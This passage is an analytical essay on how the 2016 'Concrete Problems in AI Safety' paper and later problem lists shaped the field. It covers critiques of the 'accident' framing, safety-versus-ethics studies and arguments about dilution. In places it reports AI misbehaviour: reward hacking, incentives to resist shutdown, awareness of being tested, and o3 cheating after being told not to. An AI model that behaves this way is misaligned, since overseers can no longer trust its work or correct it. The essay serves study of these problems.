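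The statement came too late to have caused the rise in support between 2016 and 2022. It probably made mentioning extinction more acceptable. In a poll that July, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement. Hardly any of them can have read a technical problem list, so they must have learned about the subject another way.

Not every signatory held the view that headlines implied. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2023) explained that he had signed even though he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to take seriously without panicking. As with the 2015 open letter, the signatories agreed on a priority but not always on the reason for it.

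The statement was connected to the lists through Hendrycks, who ran the organisation behind it. Less than two years after leaving existential risk out of the 2021 list's main text, he was collecting leading academics' signatures for a statement that used the word "extinction". His work on the 2021 list may have helped him gain their trust, but the models had also improved enormously in the meantime.

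Others who wrote the lists have become more outspoken too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had been thinking about such dangers long before the paper appeared, but his warning reflects how he sees recent systems. He now raises the subject directly, without an example like the paper's cleaning robot.

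### Jobs and money

Researchers are also more likely to respect a subject with paid jobs. One of Anthropic's founders, an engineer, remembers asking his advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety. Some told him he would need to be extremely good at decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, which was central to MIRI's agenda. Others doubted that very powerful AI was coming at all. He joined OpenAI after people there told him he could contribute to safety as an engineer.

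His advisers had given him two of the reasons that kept researchers away from safety before 2016: disbelief and not knowing what to do. The list addressed the second, but by his account he decided because he was offered a suitable job. The list's influence is hard to separate from OpenAI's, however. Schulman was already at OpenAI when he helped write the paper, and Amodei moved there soon afterwards. The researchers who told Amodei they wanted to work on safety were responding both to the paper and to a well-funded laboratory where they could act on it.

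Before the paper came out, the Future of Life Institute had awarded its first grants to academics, in 2015, and Steinhardt had announced his first workshop. The paper's list therefore joined a trend already under way, although it may have accelerated it.

### MIRI's agenda of the same summer

The best available comparison for the 2016 paper is a document that MIRI published the following month. Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to address the systems that mainstream researchers were building, unlike MIRI's more mathematical agenda of 2014. It describes eight problems, and half of them have close counterparts in the Amodei paper:

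| Taylor and colleagues | What they wanted | Counterpart in the Amodei paper |
|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Systems that avoid large, unnecessary effects on the world | Negative side effects |
| Environmental goals | Systems that pursue goals in the world instead of manipulating their own sensors | Reward hacking |
| Informed oversight | Ways for people to judge a system that may know more than they do | Scalable oversight |
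| Ambiguity identification | Systems that notice when their training data leave the right answer open | Distributional shift |

The other problems include how to make a system pursue a goal without going to extremes, and how to remove its incentives to gain resources or resist being switched off. Taylor and colleagues had in mind systems at least as capable as people, and much of their discussion is theoretical. They did not use a household robot as a running example or propose an experiment for each problem that a student could run quickly.

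The two papers appeared within weeks of each other and covered much of the same ground, but only the Amodei paper became the standard reference for mainstream researchers. Its success therefore can't be due only to its subject, or to researchers in 2016 being ready for any paper about AI safety. Prejudice against people from MIRI can't fully explain the difference either, since Taylor and Critch had just organised a workshop with Steinhardt at a leading conference.

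But the papers differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. The Amodei paper had authors at Google, OpenAI and two leading universities, publicity on the companies' blogs, press coverage, familiar examples and experiments that were ready to run. MIRI's paper had no authors at those institutions, no publicity on the companies' blogs, no press coverage, and few familiar examples or ready experiments. It also came out second, when anyone looking for an overview already had one. The founders' account suggests that the authors' credibility and careful lobbying were at least as important as the experiments. If so, a concrete problem list from less prestigious authors might have had far less effect.

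The 2016 paper can reasonably be credited with giving established researchers an acceptable way to discuss AI safety, because critics such as Etzioni welcomed it at once. It probably also contributed to the rise in support by 2019, but nobody can say how much. None of the survey results compares readers of the list with non-readers, and deployed systems, new laboratories and new grants were also increasing support.

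The evidence is weaker that the 2021 list changed opinion. Two years before it appeared, about two-thirds of researchers already wanted safety to have more priority, and the share was almost the same the summer after it appeared.

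## What the word "accident" leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deals only with accidents, in which a machine learning system causes harm by departing from its designer's goal. Critics have since argued that this focus leaves out some of the most serious risks and many of the people who know how to study them.

### Deliberate attacks

Suppose a burglar opens a face recognition lock by wearing specially printed glasses. The burglar intended this, though the lock's designer did not. Amodei and colleagues treat security as a separate subject, so they do not count the break-in as an accident. Yet the same weakness would cause an accident if the lock also opened for a neighbour who happened to wear similar patterned glasses. Whether a failure counts as an accident can therefore depend on someone's motives, even when the faulty component is the same.

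By 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Misuse covers unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones such as faking a video to disrupt an election. The two categories seem to cover everything, since people either intend a harm or they don't.

### Competition among careful actors

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the way they build and use the technology. Dafoe had earlier defended worries about extreme risk against Etzioni in the 2016 article he co-wrote.

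Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

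AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a government might fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is. They also mention monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy as harms that could occur without an accident or obvious misuse.

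More careful engineers might not help. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to release a product now or test it for another six months. If both test, each earns $5 billion. If only one tests, it earns $1 billion and its rival earns $8 billion. If neither tests, each earns $4 billion. Releasing now pays better whatever the other company does, so both release untested products, although each would have earned more if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If one company appointed more cautious managers who chose to test, it would earn $3 billion less and its rival would still release an untested product. A rule requiring both companies to test would change the outcome.

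The harm in this example can happen without either company making a machine learning error, so the 2016 definition may not apply to it. But the structural perspective gives a machine learning researcher little to work on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, and governments to develop shared norms and institutions. They offered the perspective as an addition to the other two, which makes sense because one event can have several kinds of causes.

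### Known risks

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

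Amodei and colleagues first describe accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" and later as cases where a system "produced harmful and unexpected results". These descriptions differ when a developer knows the risk and deploys anyway, because the harm can then be unintended without being unexpected. Uber's engineers did not intend to kill anyone, but they presumably knew that a car was more dangerous without its emergency brake.

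David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks most existential risk from AI will come from behaviour like this. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he compared the problem to climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently unless governments regulate it, as with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better. He also rejected the term "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though he thinks people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit.

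Several people replied that accidents are often somebody's fault. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that the US president's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people would conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them towards less caution.

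Byrnes also needed a word for a catastrophe that the people running an AI system did not want. In his experience, newcomers assume that an AI catastrophe means somebody using AI to kill people, even after he repeatedly tells them otherwise. Krueger suggested "unintentional". Another commenter proposed "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that researchers who did not feel reckless at work would think the word did not apply to them. Bensinger himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor.

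The objection is not very convincing as a claim about ordinary English, because engineers and the public regularly blame companies for accidents. It is stronger as an objection to how the 2016 list sorts accidents. A researcher looking for a wrong objective, too little oversight or a failure of learning could examine Uber's software without asking who had turned off the brake, or why. Krueger said his main target was the division into accidents and misuse, and that the 2016 paper's use of it was probably "a useful simplification in that context".

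### People the designer never considered

Amodei and colleagues did give some attention to bystanders. They describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities, or harms to others. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent need not avoid it. Ideally, the agent would understand the interests of everyone it affects and avoid harming them. Amodei and colleagues cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals, but say that practical systems of this kind are still far off.

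The word "accident" covers harm that a system causes by departing from what its designer really wanted. It leaves out harm to people whose interests conflict with what the designer wanted. If a company wants users to spend as long as possible on its app, and they lose sleep doing so, the system has met its objective. An engineer could call that objective wrong only by appealing to the interests of someone other than the company.

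Raji and Dobbe (2024) make this one of their main criticisms in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which they wrote at the AI Now Institute, a New York centre that studied AI's effects on society. They argue that the people who control a system set its priorities, sometimes knowing that these conflict with the wellbeing of people with less influence. They took three of the five listed problems, found real deployments that seemed to fit each, and looked at what had gone wrong.

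### Three listed problems in real deployments

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose the Uber crash and an earlier one in Florida, which killed the driver of a Tesla Model S in May 2016. Both companies were collecting data on public roads to improve their software. Journalists concentrated on the technical failures. Uber's software had not identified a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's had not distinguished the white side of a truck from the sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes, looked beyond these failures.

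Uber's test driver had been looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of their drivers' behaviour and warn them, but rarely did, and the NTSB blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken control but did not. The NTSB found that he had relied too heavily on the automation, and that Tesla's method of checking whether he was touching the steering wheel did not keep him engaged. Both cars had a person who could intervene, a safeguard similar to those researchers study in gridworlds. It failed on the road because nobody had made sure that person was ready to intervene.

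Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. Subscribers could sue because US law protects video records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have compromised without the threat of a lawsuit, and note that complaints about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, had not changed companies' decisions much.

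They also describe harms that occur before a system takes any action. Developers of face recognition collect millions of faces, companies pay workers badly to label disturbing images, and training large models uses a lot of energy. A penalty on an agent's side effects could not prevent these harms, because the agent does not exist yet.

The example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center developed with IBM's Watson system, spending $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on medical guidelines and published studies. The advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, based on a trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The project closed before doctors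 trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

But the drug can't explain the closure, because Raji and Dobbe date the discovery to 2018 and the article they cite on the closure appeared in 2017. They also use the listed terms loosely. Uber's and Tesla's "exploration" was the companies' decision to test on public roads, not something a learning agent tried.

Raji and Dobbe called the paper an initial investigation. They chose cases that fitted their headings instead of sampling failures systematically, and they left out reward hacking and distributional shift. Leaving out distributional shift matters because Tesla's failure to recognise the truck looks like an example of it. Their evidence therefore can't show how often institutions, rather than software, are to blame.

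A technical diagnosis can be correct and still incomplete. The Florida crash would probably not have happened if the car had recognised the truck, or if the driver had braked in time. Raji and Dobbe argue that everyone expected these experimental products to make mistakes, so the precautions around them mattered more. They want researchers to study how engineers build and maintain systems, to test their categories against real failures, and to let the people affected help decide what counts as safe.

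### Whose work counts as safety research

Raji and Dobbe's paper would itself count as safety research if the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider this simple view in *What Is AI Safety?* and find it appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The question of what counts as safety research has become more important as the field has grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine learning conferences, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

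In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to establish what the field contains by reviewing its publications. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2016 list. They found 2,783 candidates, kept 383, and sorted these by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels or corrupted images. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included work on agents that seize their own reward signal and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

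A later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), reported that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar conclude that safety research continues an older engineering tradition, and that defining it by existential risk could drive away people who care about safety for other reasons. They do not want researchers to stop studying existential risk.

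The review's search method partly determined this result. Papers in the databases qualified only if they contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data. "Fair" and "harm" were not among the search terms. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on extreme risk appears. The review is good evidence that many engineers publish work under the heading of safety, but it could not show how many sociologists or lawyers study the same harms under other names.

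The same researchers got a different result when they changed the sample. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added nearly 1,400 safety papers, mostly from laboratories and institutes, and compared the full collection with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. The safety papers were mainly about anticipating risks from AI's growing capabilities, while the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred. Both groups of papers raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

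In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community founded on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority. They examine four activities that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, comes across *Superintelligence*, and ends up building language models at a technology company.

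Ahmed's team and the 2025 reviewers mostly describe different groups. Someone who makes image classifiers robust to noise may never have visited the forums, and the forums' regular users may publish little that databases index. Ahmed and colleagues argue that understanding the community's moral convictions is essential to judging its claims. That is reasonable where there is little evidence and forecasts depend on judgement, but knowing those convictions doesn't show that a particular claim is false.

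*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) also provides some evidence of how separate the safety and ethics communities are. It classified 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, counting 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. Researchers from different communities were also harder to connect through shared co-authors, with 16.9 per cent of pairs linked within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the community labels were shuffled at random.

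Roytburg and Miller's own figures also suggest that the division between safety and ethics is less complete. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent had used vocabulary from both fields. Roytburg and Miller say that a small elite connects the two communities, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would exist without any division between the fields.

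Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 list with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda, but their data begin four years later and can't show whether the list caused the separation. Both main ethics conferences started in 2018, so fairness researchers were soon building a community of their own. The lists did make safety easier for engineers to join, since the work they proposed was to develop new algorithms and benchmarks. They offered much less to historians and sociologists, whose methods produce neither.

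### The case for a narrow definition

Machine learning researchers can see what to change when the definition of an accident places the fault in the training process. If a car confused a white truck with the sky, they might add new training images and a test. The company's inadequate safety culture is at least as important, but a doctoral student in machine learning can't do much about it. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar complaint about AI ethics, that its calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for an engineer to implement.

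Findings about institutions can also lead to technical work. Once investigators know that drivers stop paying attention, engineers can build better ways to detect inattention. No one would have found that problem by following the 2016 categories, but people trained on them could help solve it.

Amodei and colleagues also saw value in studying other harms, writing that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy". But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about collaborations in which one group works on fairness, another works on alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. Problems that need both kinds of expertise can then go unstudied. This could easily happen with a death involving a test car, where software, managers and commercial pressures all contributed.

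A paper can use the word "accident" and still propose remedies beyond engineering. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) used it to urge policymakers to act on failures in cars, hospitals and power plants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who worked at Google, discusses accidents and misuse but also the responsibilities of users, developers and society. It criticises existing evaluations for testing only the model and not how people use it. Dafoe and the side-effects researcher Victoria Krakovna were both coauthors.

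The 2021 list addresses part of the criticism. It includes deliberate attackers, and the crisis tools in its systemic safety area might make a frightened government less likely to escalate, which is close to the danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. But these tools would not remove the incentive to strike first, or the incentive for two companies to skip testing. The standards and partnerships recommended in the appendix might help with skipped testing, but the list's twelve problems do not include competition itself or the working conditions of people who label data.

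## Whether the lists weakened concern about catastrophe

Raji and Dobbe criticised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for drawing the boundaries of safety research too narrowly. Some of the people most worried about extinction make nearly the opposite complaint. They think the field let in so many researchers and topics that catastrophic risk became a minor interest within it. This is the charge of dilution, and it combines four claims:

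- Researchers who join without hearing about catastrophe never come to care about it.
- Problems chosen because they are tractable draw effort away from the hard ones.
- The word "safety" stretches until ordinary reliability work counts.
- Methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones.

Each claim could be true without the others. The claim about weak and strong systems matters most, because someone who has never worried about extinction can still build a safeguard against it, as long as the safeguard keeps working as AI becomes more capable.

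### Shares and numbers

The amount of work on catastrophe can rise while its share of a field's total work falls. In a hypothetical example, a field grows from 100 researchers to 2,000 after a problem list appears.

| Invented example | All safety researchers | Working on catastrophic risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Afterwards, if newcomers only add to the field | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
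| Afterwards, if the new problems also lure people away | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The share of people working on catastrophic risk falls sharply in both outcomes. But if newcomers only add to the field, the number of people working on it more than triples, which anyone who fears a catastrophe should welcome. If some people also leave that work for the new problems, the original effort falls by a third.

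Being a small share of the field can harm work on catastrophic risk even when the number of people doing it has grown. The majority reviews the papers, sits on the hiring committees and advises the funders, so a student with an unusual idea about catastrophic risk may find nobody able to judge it. The number should also be compared with what it would have been without the list. If 200 people work on catastrophic risk but 400 would have done so without the list, the list has reduced the number.

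The field has certainly grown. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI had about 55 staff and a technical safety team of two, himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, called an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide plausible. By 2026 safety accounted for about 8 per cent of papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Given this growth, the absolute amount of work on catastrophic risk has very probably risen, though a count of all safety papers can't show by how much. Krakovna's tally of long-term papers at the 2019 ICLR workshop gives their share for only one day, so it can't show a trend.

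### What entrants came to believe

A machine learning researcher can take a problem from the 2021 list, solve part of it and publish the result without reading anything about existential risk. There is little evidence on whether researchers who enter the field this way become concerned about that risk later.

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that concern did not fall across machine learning as a whole. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose while the median estimate of the danger did not change. If the 2016 list helped raise support, it did so without changing how worried the typical researcher was. But most respondents had probably never worked on a listed problem.

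Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts is more favourable to the critics. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the 2016 list does not argue for it, so someone could know the list well without coming across it. However, Field surveyed AI experts in general rather than people the lists had recruited.

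A person can even help write a list without sharing the fear behind it, as Nicholas Carlini did. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model it had been reluctant to release. Carlini went as Google's representative, intending to argue that this caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 but for the wrong reasons, since it was harmless only because it was not capable enough to do harm. Two years after the dinner he coauthored *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. By March 2025 he was worried about automated fraud, mass surveillance, unemployment and the concentration of power, and he placed extinction further along the same spectrum, as a less likely and later harm.

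He did become concerned, but because language models were improving, not because of his years of research on adversarial attacks. He published the essay between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic. Leaving existential risk out of the list's main text may not have delayed concern in someone like him, since he had already met people who feared advanced AI and had disagreed with them.

The interview with Wiblin suggests that concern about catastrophe had not weakened among the colleagues who told Amodei that his work on human preferences was just machine learning. Most people at OpenAI already thought long-term safety was worth considering, but many of them doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. The sceptics knew the purpose of the work but couldn't see how the technical problem served it. Amodei responded by writing another paper that drew the connection more clearly. Evidently,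 people can miss the concern about catastrophe behind a concrete experiment even when they are looking for it.

Other researchers came to safety through ideas that the lists left out. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls one case in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, began to take "situational awareness" seriously after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk about it there. The term refers to a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it. Ngo's impression is that this was one of the main reasons Sutskever turned to alignment research. The concept did not fit naturally into standard machine learning terms, so it would have been difficult to include in a list written in those terms.

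Ngo also thinks that translating such ideas for machine learning researchers could distort them. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", which is when a system learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. A robot trained to fetch rubbish in rooms where all the rubbish is red might learn to fetch rubbish or to fetch red things, and both goals fit everything it has seen. The term implies that the robot generalised incorrectly, but Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that nothing in the training defines correct generalisation. He regards the pressure to engage with machine learning on its own terms, including his own part in it, as a significant mistake. He concedes that mainstream researchers pushed alignment researchers to be more precise, and that putting some ideas in machine learning terms led to interesting experiments.

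Settling the matter would require asking researchers who came to AI safety through a listed problem, such as those who wrote the 14 papers on adversarial examples at the 2019 workshop. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on what they work on or worry about now. Fellowship surveys show that most alumni are still in AI safety, but those surveys mainly tracked applicants who had wanted to work on safety from the start.

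Whether the lists weakened concern also depends on what these entrants would have done if the lists had been open about catastrophe. David Krueger told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". If they are right, a list that openly discussed catastrophe in 2016 would have persuaded few researchers to worry about it, and most of the entrants who never came to share that concern would have stayed outside the field. Karnofsky's conversations that year suggest that researchers were less dismissive, so more open lists might have persuaded some of them.

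### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accuses most safety researchers of working on the problems that are easy to study rather than the ones that need solving. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He explains it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice studies how to get a model to report what it knows, even if something has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, but she has no results and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate between AI systems, gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has made progress on something, even though it is hard to measure whether he has made human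 survival more likely, and so over time the field fills with people like him.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of Alice's problem, sees nowhere to start and flinches away within seconds. Then she finds a reason to work on something easier, such as the hope that future AI systems will solve the rest.

Yudkowsky made a harsher version of the charge in 2022. He argued that the field selects for people who work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that a billion dollars spent on such a field would mostly produce noise. He thought researchers should instead work on the problems that would kill everyone if left unsolved, including those on which nobody has made progress.

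Concrete problem lists are open to the criticism that they draw researchers towards easy problems, because they consist of problems a student can start on now. Wentworth, however, blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups rather than the lists. He thinks it brings in undergraduates who lack the technical depth to make progress on the hard problems, and he would rather recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. Students in those groups generally hear about extinction early. If he is right that they still drift towards easy problems, stating the concern about catastrophe openly would not have kept the field on the hard ones.

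Wentworth says he is not trying to prove that most researchers are looking in the wrong place. He says his story about Alice and Bob would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. One later reviewer of the post thought that much of what he condemns is sensible attention to what people can solve, and said he was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS programme. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem.

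Specialists disagree about which problems are hard and important. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that well-informed researchers often gave him opposite advice on drafts of the 2021 list. Some thought certain problems in the alignment section were unimportant, while others thought those same problems were the most critical. He and his coauthors responded by including most research directions. This disagreement makes it difficult to say how many researchers have turned away from the important problems.

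Amodei defended starting with tractable problems. He told Wiblin that researchers should first work on the problems they can identify, and that problems specific to powerful systems would have to wait until late in the process unless somebody identified them sooner. He was relaxed about the possibility that his own work would prove irrelevant. If it did, he reasoned, nobody could have worked on safety that early anyway, and he would merely have spent the time on another part of machine learning.

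That reasoning assumes that irrelevant work is harmless. Wei Dai, who has long taken part in online discussions of alignment, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that even successful work can do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until the problem is solved.

Suppose a company's leaders know of one safety problem that will take six years to solve, but have never heard of a more obscure one that will take eight. They would release their system after six years, two years too early. If many new researchers joined and solved the known problem in four years, the company would release the system four years too early.

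The argument depends on leaders waiting for known faults to be fixed before AI systems are used. A commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems regardless of known faults, fixing those faults makes the systems safer without hastening their release. Wei Dai also records a reply he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may need to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on less legible ones.

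Wei Dai's conclusion is more favorable to the lists than it first appears, because he thinks making an obscure problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did this for reward hacking when it gathered scattered findings under one name and explained them to people who built AI systems. By his standard, that part of the list was among the most useful contributions the paper could have made, whatever the value of further papers on a problem everyone already understands.

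### What the word "safety" came to cover

The claim that the meaning of "safety" widened is the best supported of the four, since workshops accepted papers on fairness, noise and image classifiers under that heading. It is less clear whether this weakened concern about catastrophe. Relabeling a robustness paper as safety work takes nothing from research on catastrophic risk unless it also diverts grants, jobs or reviewers' attention from that research.

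Jon Gauthier, a young researcher who attended a 2018 Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety, objected to calling much of this research "safety". He thought it was just better machine learning, or a more careful statement of what a system should do. In his view, the label added nothing and could give AI safety an undeserved bad reputation. He preferred to say that he wanted AI to be more robust or more ethical, without mentioning a threat to humanity.

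Counting work that makes AI more capable as safety is a more serious stretch. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) names *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step in a turn towards practical, experimental research. He argues that this turn eventually erased the distinction between alignment and building more powerful systems.

One of Ngo's examples is about John Schulman, who co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 lists. By 2021 Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him justifying it as alignment research, roughly on the grounds that models that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined the project. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

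Ngo also cites a result from OpenAI's work on human feedback. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate good examples. The method, which grew out of the scalable oversight problem, advanced alignment because it made the model do more of what people want. It also made the model more attractive to users, a commercial advantage that helped start a race.

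Ngo complains that people who set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities did the reverse, though he does not say he is sure that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. A reader of another post in his series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, thought it unclear that these people had made a mistake. The reader argued that capabilities were much easier to advance, and that drawing attention to the importance of AGI was bound to make some people race towards it.

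Amodei, Christiano and many of their colleagues knew the arguments about catastrophe well, so ignorance of them explains little of this. The laboratory was pursuing AGI anyway, and that probably mattered more than the list. Still, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had recommended scalable oversight partly because it would help reinforcement learning in general, and it gave readers no way to tell when that benefit had become the main effect of the work.

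### From a mislabelled photograph to a powerful system

Amodei argued for the list on the grounds that small and extreme failures have the same structure. He told Wiblin that he wanted a thread running from the short term to the long term. For distributional shift, the short-term example is the photo-labelling system that was given faces unlike those it had trained on. A later example is an AGI that trains in a simulation and breaks things when it enters the real world. The most extreme is a superintelligence building its first Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. In each case the system encounters conditions that its training did not prepare it for. Researchers could therefore study the early failures and update their methods as the systems grew.

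He saw "a magic of empiricism" in this approach, because long chains of reasoning about future machines easily lose contact with reality. He acknowledged that lessons from weak systems might not generalise.

Hendrycks made a similar argument about researchers rather than machines, saying that a field that ignores present risks will not face unfamiliar ones. He told the Alignment Newsletter that he wanted the field to take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. As an example of how far it had to go, he said that researchers considered recognizing ordinary handwritten digits a solved problem, yet still had no program that was reliable on unusual ones.

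Carlini applies this to the public. He expects job losses and automated crime to come before any threat of extinction, and thinks rules made for those harms would be easier to extend to worse ones. He also explains how he could be wrong. AI might go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, leaving no time to learn from smaller disasters. Or the smaller disasters might happen slowly and in plain sight, so that people get used to them.

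Gauthier's doubts concerned the technology that would come in between. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 working horses, and their dung, urine and carcasses threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste, but cars and electric trams then replaced the horses and brought dangers that no expert on horse waste could have anticipated. Safety researchers could likewise study a problem that disappears, or produce a solution that works only with the old technology. Gauthier listed assumptions that might not last, including the division between training and use, and the idea that a system has a definite objective to maximise. He suggested that specifying rewards, which seemed important in 2018, might also become obsolete.

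Eight years later, the problems have lasted better than he feared, but the methods have lasted less well. Reward hacking, once seen in a boat in a video game, is now a common fault in coding agents built on very different technology. Among the methods, learning from human preferences carried over from Atari games to chatbots. But relative reachability, which averages over every possible state of a small world, has no direct use for a language model working on real software, and most of the other remedies tested on gridworlds have not been used beyond them.

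Language models also changed how people give a machine its goal. Ngo recalls that researchers who thought goals came from reward functions once saw even instructing an AI in ordinary language as a kind of mistake. A designer can now tell a system not to break anything on its way across the room, which in 2016 would have required a penalty for breaking each vase. This made goals easier to state, but it did not make it easier to get a system to pursue them. METR found, for example, that o3 kept cheating after being told not to.

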